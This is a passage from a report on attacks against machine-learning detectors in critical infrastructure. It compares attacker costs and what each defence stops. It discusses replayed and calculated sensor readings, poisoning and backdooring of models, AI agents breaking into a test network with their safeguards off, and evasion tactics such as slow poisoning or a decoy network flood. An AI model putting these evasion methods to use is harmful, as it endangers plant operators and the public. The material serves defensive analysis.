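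Security teams miss some intrusions, and attackers may not notice all of their own successes. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that US government testers took over large parts of the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few for a reliable rate, but a team that misses an intruder on its network would probably also miss a small change to its sensor readings. Victims may also keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputation or avoid revealing a weakness.

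The rarity of calculated attacks is better evidence about costs, because attackers generally choose the cheapest method that works. If a blurred logo gets past a detector, a phisher has no reason to use a calculated attack. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why his company should give priority to adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already got past detectors. He also said that the expensive part for criminals was engineering many varied attacks, not the optimisation. This suggests that calculated attacks are rare because crude ones are often good enough, though that could change if detectors improve or the engineering becomes cheaper.

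### Four kinds of cost

An attacker needs access, knowledge and computation, and risks being caught. The table compares attacks from earlier sections on these four points.

| Attack | Access | Knowledge | Computation | Risk of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay a plant's readings | Nearly all the detector's inputs | When the plant runs normally | None | Low with full control, often high with partial control |
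| Calculate false readings | A few sensors | The detector, or recordings to train a substitute | Often seconds or less per set of readings | Low, unless a second detector checks them |
| Put attack records in a training archive | Write access to the archive | What the later attack will look like | None | Low at first, but the records remain as evidence |
| Flip bits to ruin a model | A program on the same machine | Often no weights | Minutes | High, because the model stops working |
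| Flip bits to plant a backdoor | A program on the same machine | The weights and a map of the memory | More, including a search for suitable bits | Lower, and reloading the model removes the evidence |
| Add a false diagnosis | A job with access to the records | Which codes raise the payment | None | Depends on audits |

Skilled labour usually costs attackers more than computation, as the phishing competition showed, but researchers often leave it out of their estimates. In the review by Apruzzese and colleagues, 27% of papers didn't mention costs at all.

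The effort an attack takes usually depends most on access, which some attackers can get more easily than others. Billing staff can add a false diagnosis with almost no effort, while an outsider would first have to break into the hospital's network. Different attacks would also be easy for a sensor contractor and for the engineer who trains the detector, so neither data attacks nor model attacks are easier for everyone.

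Knowledge of the model can also be easy to get if the model is public or if recordings are enough to train a substitute. But an intruder needs time on the network to make those recordings, which increases the risk of detection, as does querying a live detector. Mislabelling records or replaying old readings requires neither queries nor a copy of the model, so these crude attacks have an advantage when the attacker already has enough access.

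### What AI agents change

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands and responding to the results. Agents have recently become much better at breaking into networks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

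The models had to obtain a scrambled form of an administrator's password that would give them control of the research department's Windows computers. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost \$168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and \$429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about \$50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

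A real attack would probably cost more than \$168. That was the price of access under favourable conditions, and it doesn't include the risk of being caught. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in the router's settings let them pose as computers inside the network. Zorz adds that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and that one of Windows' security features was off. Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore can't show whether an agent could avoid detection or cause damage on a live network.

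Safeguards on commercial models may only delay cheap intrusion, because attackers can run downloadable models on their own computers. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that such models were about seven months behind the leading commercial ones in an easier test by the institute.

Zero Energy is an office network, but agents have also made progress in attacking industrial equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. In *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, Geller (2026) describes newly discovered flaws in internet-connected devices as a sign that critical infrastructure is still vulnerable. Flaws like these could give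 an attacker access to sensors as well as office computers.

Cheaper intrusion makes both data and models easier to reach. If the same administrator account controls a plant's data historian and the computer that trains its detector, an intruder with that account can change old readings, relabel records, copy the weights or replace the model file. The institute's test included none of these steps, so it doesn't show which an agent would do best.

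If agents make attacks cheaper, the effect on an attacker's choice depends on which costs fall. Suppose that replaying all of a plant's readings costs \$100,000, all for access. Calculating false readings costs \$40,000 for access to a few sensors and \$50,000 to copy the detector. The table shows what happens if agents make some of this work 90% cheaper.

| What becomes 90% cheaper | Replay | Calculated readings |
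|---|---|---|
| Nothing | \$100,000 | \$90,000 |
| Reaching the sensors and copying the detector | \$10,000 | \$9,000 |
| Reaching the sensors only | \$10,000 | \$54,000 |
| Copying the detector only | \$100,000 | \$45,000 |

If the effort required falls equally for both attacks, the easier one stays easier, although many more people can now carry out either. Replay becomes more attractive if agents are better at reaching sensors, and calculated readings become more attractive if agents are better at stealing models. The second possibility deserves attention because the models in the Zero Energy test designed experiments and built their own tools, which is the sort of engineering that has made sophisticated attacks difficult. However, nobody asked them to attack a machine-learning detector.

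Defenders can use the same technology. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes a six-month programme of subsidised security tools that also covers electricity grid operators. If these tools make networks harder to enter, they could raise the cost of both kinds of attack again, but they would do less to stop people who already have access, such as a billing clerk who adds a false diagnosis.

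## What each kind of defence stops

Every defence checks a particular property of the data or the model, and does not stop an attack that leaves that property intact. For example, a billing clerk with a valid password and digital signature can add a false diagnosis to a patient's file. The hospital can then prove who entered the diagnosis and when, but not that the patient has the illness.

### Signatures and provenance records

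A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. In practice, changing even one digit of the file changes the hash. The owner signs a file by combining its hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A provenance record lists where data came from and who has changed it since.

*AI Data Security* (NSA et al., 2025) recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not secretly rewrite. Such a ledger would expose late additions to patients' files, like those at The Villages Health, but not a false diagnosis that a doctor records during the visit.

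Live readings have the same weakness. If a sensor signs each water level it reports and an intruder on the network changes 3.9 metres to 3.2, the signature no longer matches. But if the intruder reprograms the sensor to report 3.2, the signature is valid. A replayed reading also has a valid signature, so the sensor must sign the time or a counter along with the level, and the receiver must reject old values. A plant may have to replace older sensors that can't do this.

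The benefit is clearest for data from the web. NSA and its partners estimate that, in many cases, an attacker could buy enough expired web addresses to poison an image collection for about \$1,000. If the collection's curator publishes a hash of each original picture, a developer can discard any picture that has changed, though this also discards pictures that someone has only resized.

A hash can't detect poisoning that happened before the hash was made. For example, Wikipedia publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before the copying starts, and a hash of that copy would match the poisoned text. NSA and its partners cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

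### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model the right answers to adversarial examples. In its usual form, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} J(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

where $J$ is the loss, $x_i$ a training input, $y_i$ its correct label and $\delta$ a change no larger than $\epsilon$. For each input, the software searches for the most harmful permitted change, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered input. These repeated searches make the training expensive, and the hardened model is usually less accurate on ordinary data.

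In the power-grid tests by Riya and colleagues, adversarial training helped considerably, but more than a third of the adversarial examples still got through.

Many defences against adversarial examples have been broken. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences. It lists only three approaches as having held up: adversarial training and two that offer mathematical guarantees.

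### Certified robustness

A certified defence proves that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing does this by adding random noise to many copies of an input and taking the model's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the copies set off an alarm, the alarm will survive any change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

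Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of normally distributed values fall. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the readings.

The four-sensor detector has weights $(2, -1, 3, -2)$ and raises an alarm when the score is above zero. For an input that scores 0.6, about 92% of noisy copies set off the alarm when $\sigma = 0.1$, so $R$ is about 0.14. An attacker can't silence the alarm by lowering the third reading by 0.1, which is within $R$, but can by lowering it by 0.3, which is outside the guarantee.

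Smoothing takes time because the model must run on every copy. At a millisecond each, 1,000 copies would take a second, the whole interval between readings on the WADI water testbed. Vassilev and colleagues add that smoothing typically certifies only some of a model's predictions. Formal verification, the other approach with guarantees, analyses the network's calculations directly but is hard to apply to large networks.

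Neither adversarial training nor a certificate helps against a replay attack. The replayed readings are genuine records of normal operation, so a detector that classifies them as normal is correct for the data it receives, and a more robust model would classify them the same way.

### Filtering the training data

Some filters look for outliers. Vassilev and colleagues describe another that trains the model with and without each record and drops any record that lowers accuracy. For an archive of 10,000 records, this could require 10,000 extra training runs. Robust training changes how the model learns. Jagielski and colleagues' version undid nearly all the damage from their own poisoning attack.

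These methods work best against poison that does widespread damage. A backdoor hardly affects accuracy on ordinary data, so an accuracy test gives little reason to drop the records that created it. Vassilev and colleagues also report that filtering is less effective when the attacker controls only a small share of the data.

Voting can guarantee that a small amount of poison won't change a decision. Suppose an operator splits 10,000 records into 50 equal parts and trains a detector on each. If 40 detectors raise an alarm and 10 don't, an attacker has to change 15 votes to remove the majority. Each poisoned record affects only the detector that trains on it, so 14 of them aren't enough. But 14 records are 0.14% of the archive, far below the 1% contamination that badly damaged several detectors in the SWaT tests. Each detector also learns from just 200 records, which would probably make it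 less accurate.

Two pieces of advice from NSA and its partners need qualifying. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but Clarke and colleagues later found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They also suggest that gradual changes in a model's data or performance are more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. An attacker can exploit that rule by introducing poison slowly, as Kravchik and colleagues did to get it past a water plant's detector.

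### Independent sensors and physical checks

A second sensor can reveal a false reading even if no one knows how the attacker chose it. This works only if the attacker cannot reach the second sensor, and one intruder may be able to reach two level sensors on the same controller. A float switch wired directly to the pump could prevent an overflow even if every reading on the network were false.

Two sensors that disagree show that something is wrong but not which reading to trust. A third sensor allows a majority vote but adds expense and maintenance. If each sensor independently gives a bad reading on 1% of days, at least one of the three will do so on about 3% of days.

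A cheaper option is to collect the same reading by two routes, as Sheng and colleagues did at SWaT. This cut one detector's average time to raise an alarm from about three minutes to four seconds, but it doesn't help if the sensor itself sends false values.

Physical checks test whether the readings can all be true together, so they would miss a fully consistent injection. With the lower limit that Liu and colleagues added, the residual test caught about nine in ten of the generated attacks on their 14-bus grid, with a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. A control centre that ran the test every five minutes would get about 12 false alarms a day.

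### Audits of records

An audit compares a record with something outside it, such as a patient, a car or a former employer. If a share $f$ of records is false and an auditor recognises every false record, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of $n$ is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of claims are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one claim in 10,000 is false, the chance is 3%. Random audits can therefore reveal a widespread practice but will probably miss a single lie, although heavy penalties may deter people even when detection is unlikely.

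Software can do some of the checking, but it makes mistakes. In the CV study by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, it probably wrongly flagged about 280 applicants for hidden text. It also cannot detect an invented job written in ordinary visible type.

Audits and investigations can also be slow. Kaiser's affiliates settled about seven years after the last of the disputed records, so Medicare had made payments based on those diagnoses long before it recovered any money.

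### Signed model files

An operator can check a model file's signature whenever the software loads the file. The check reveals even a single edited weight and doesn't affect accuracy. At one gigabyte a second, checking a 16-gigabyte file takes 16 seconds.

Like a published fingerprint, a signature doesn't detect tampering that happened before it was created, nor does it detect bit flips in memory or altered library code. NSA and its partners advise buyers to require suppliers to certify that their models are free of known compromised data, but a supplier can't rule out poisoned data it hasn't detected.

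Buyers can also inspect a finished model for backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that try to reconstruct the trigger, generally on the assumption that it is a fixed pattern. Another method trains a classifier to recognise tampered models, but this requires training thousands of example models first. Vassilev and colleagues call protection against models poisoned in the supply chain a critical open problem.

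### Combining network alerts with model performance

An intrusion detector such as SNORT checks network traffic, not whether a picture is genuine. If someone alters a stored video before an authorised computer sends it, the packets still come from the right computer in the right format. That is why random noise did not raise SNORT's alert rate in the driving-video tests by Chuprov and colleagues.

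The KISS tool combines SNORT's alerts with measurements of the object detector's performance. When performance drops, KISS reports an attack on the network if alerts surge at the same time, and a manipulated input if they don't. One measurement is the number of objects found in a received frame divided by the number found in the original. For example, finding six cars in the received frame and ten in the original gives a ratio of 0.6, which is outside the accepted range of 0.99 to 1.01.

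KISS distinguished the two attacks in the video tests, but these measurements need the original video. The operator of a live road camera doesn't have that original and would have to compare each frame with what the camera usually records. Fog or a dirty lens could then look like a manipulated input. Chuprov and colleagues tested the tool on the same 34 videos they used to choose its thresholds.

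A second test used 663 images, including ten with added noise and 15 damaged by flooding. KISS detected all ten noisy images but raised 98 false alarms, so about 9% of its alarms were correct. If one image in 10,000 were manipulated, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 1,500 false alarms for each manipulated image.

Chuprov and colleagues acknowledge that KISS may misclassify simultaneous attacks. An attacker could therefore start a small network flood while altering the video, so that staff look for the fault in the network. Replaying an old video of an empty road might avoid detection altogether, because it need not cause network alerts or lower the model's confidence.

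### Official guidance for operators

NIST's taxonomy covers attacks on both data and models in more detail than the other official documents. It is voluntary and mainly describes attacks, defences and their limits. Shapira and colleagues point out that it leaves system owners to decide which risks matter most. A water company could use it to list possible attacks on a detector, but would have to decide for itself whether to spend money on a second sensor or on adversarial training.

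The guidance that the NSA and its partners published in May 2025 is more practical but concentrates on data. They ask organisations to use trusted sources, control access, encrypt and sign data, and filter it before each training run. If the database fails its certificate check, they advise stopping the run and auditing the database. They say much less about adversarial examples and give no specific advice on falsified sensor readings.

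CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, with other agencies, published voluntary guidance in December 2025 on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. They mention data poisoning and adversarial inputs only briefly, but several of their measures would limit the damage from either:

- Staff should check AI output against alternative sensors, such as vibration or temperature sensors, or their own senses.
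- Operators should log the AI system's inputs and outputs and define a known good state to restore.
- People should stay involved in critical decisions, and AI systems based on language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions.
- Data should leave the control network without giving the AI system a permanent route back in.
- Suppliers should disclose what AI their products contain and where the models run.
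- The plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

Falling back to conventional control removes a corrupted model from the process, but the conventional controller will make the same mistake if it receives the same false reading. Manual control is also hard to maintain. In a survey cited by the OT Cyber Coalition's industry report *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026), only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

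More specific guidance may follow. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will suggest risk-management practices for operators in sectors such as energy, water and transport, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

### Defences set against attacks

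The table shows which attacks each defence can stop or reveal. "Altered model" includes changes to the model's file and to its weights in memory.

| Defence | False or replayed readings | False records | Poisoned training data | Adversarial examples | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed data and provenance | Changes after signing; replay if the signature covers the time | Later edits | Changes after signing | Changes after signing | No |
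| Adversarial training | No | No | No | Many small changes | No |
| Certified robustness to input changes | No | No | No | Changes below a proven size | No |
| Data filtering and robust training | No | No | Crude poison; backdoors less often | No | No |
| Independent sensors | Yes, if out of the attacker's reach | No | False readings before they enter the archive | Changes large enough to cause a disagreement | No, but a separate cut-off can limit the harm |
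| Physical checks | Inconsistent readings | No | Inconsistent readings | Inconsistent changes | No |
| Audits | If someone inspects the equipment | Some, depending on the sample | Some, depending on the sample | Rarely | No |
| Signed model files | No | No | No | No | Files changed after signing, but not memory |
| Network alerts with model performance | Only if performance drops | No | No | Only if performance drops | Severe damage, but not its cause |
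| Fallback to non-AI control | No, if it uses the same sensors | No, if staff rely on the same records | Yes, once someone notices | Yes, once someone notices, unless the change also misleads the controller | Yes, once someone notices |
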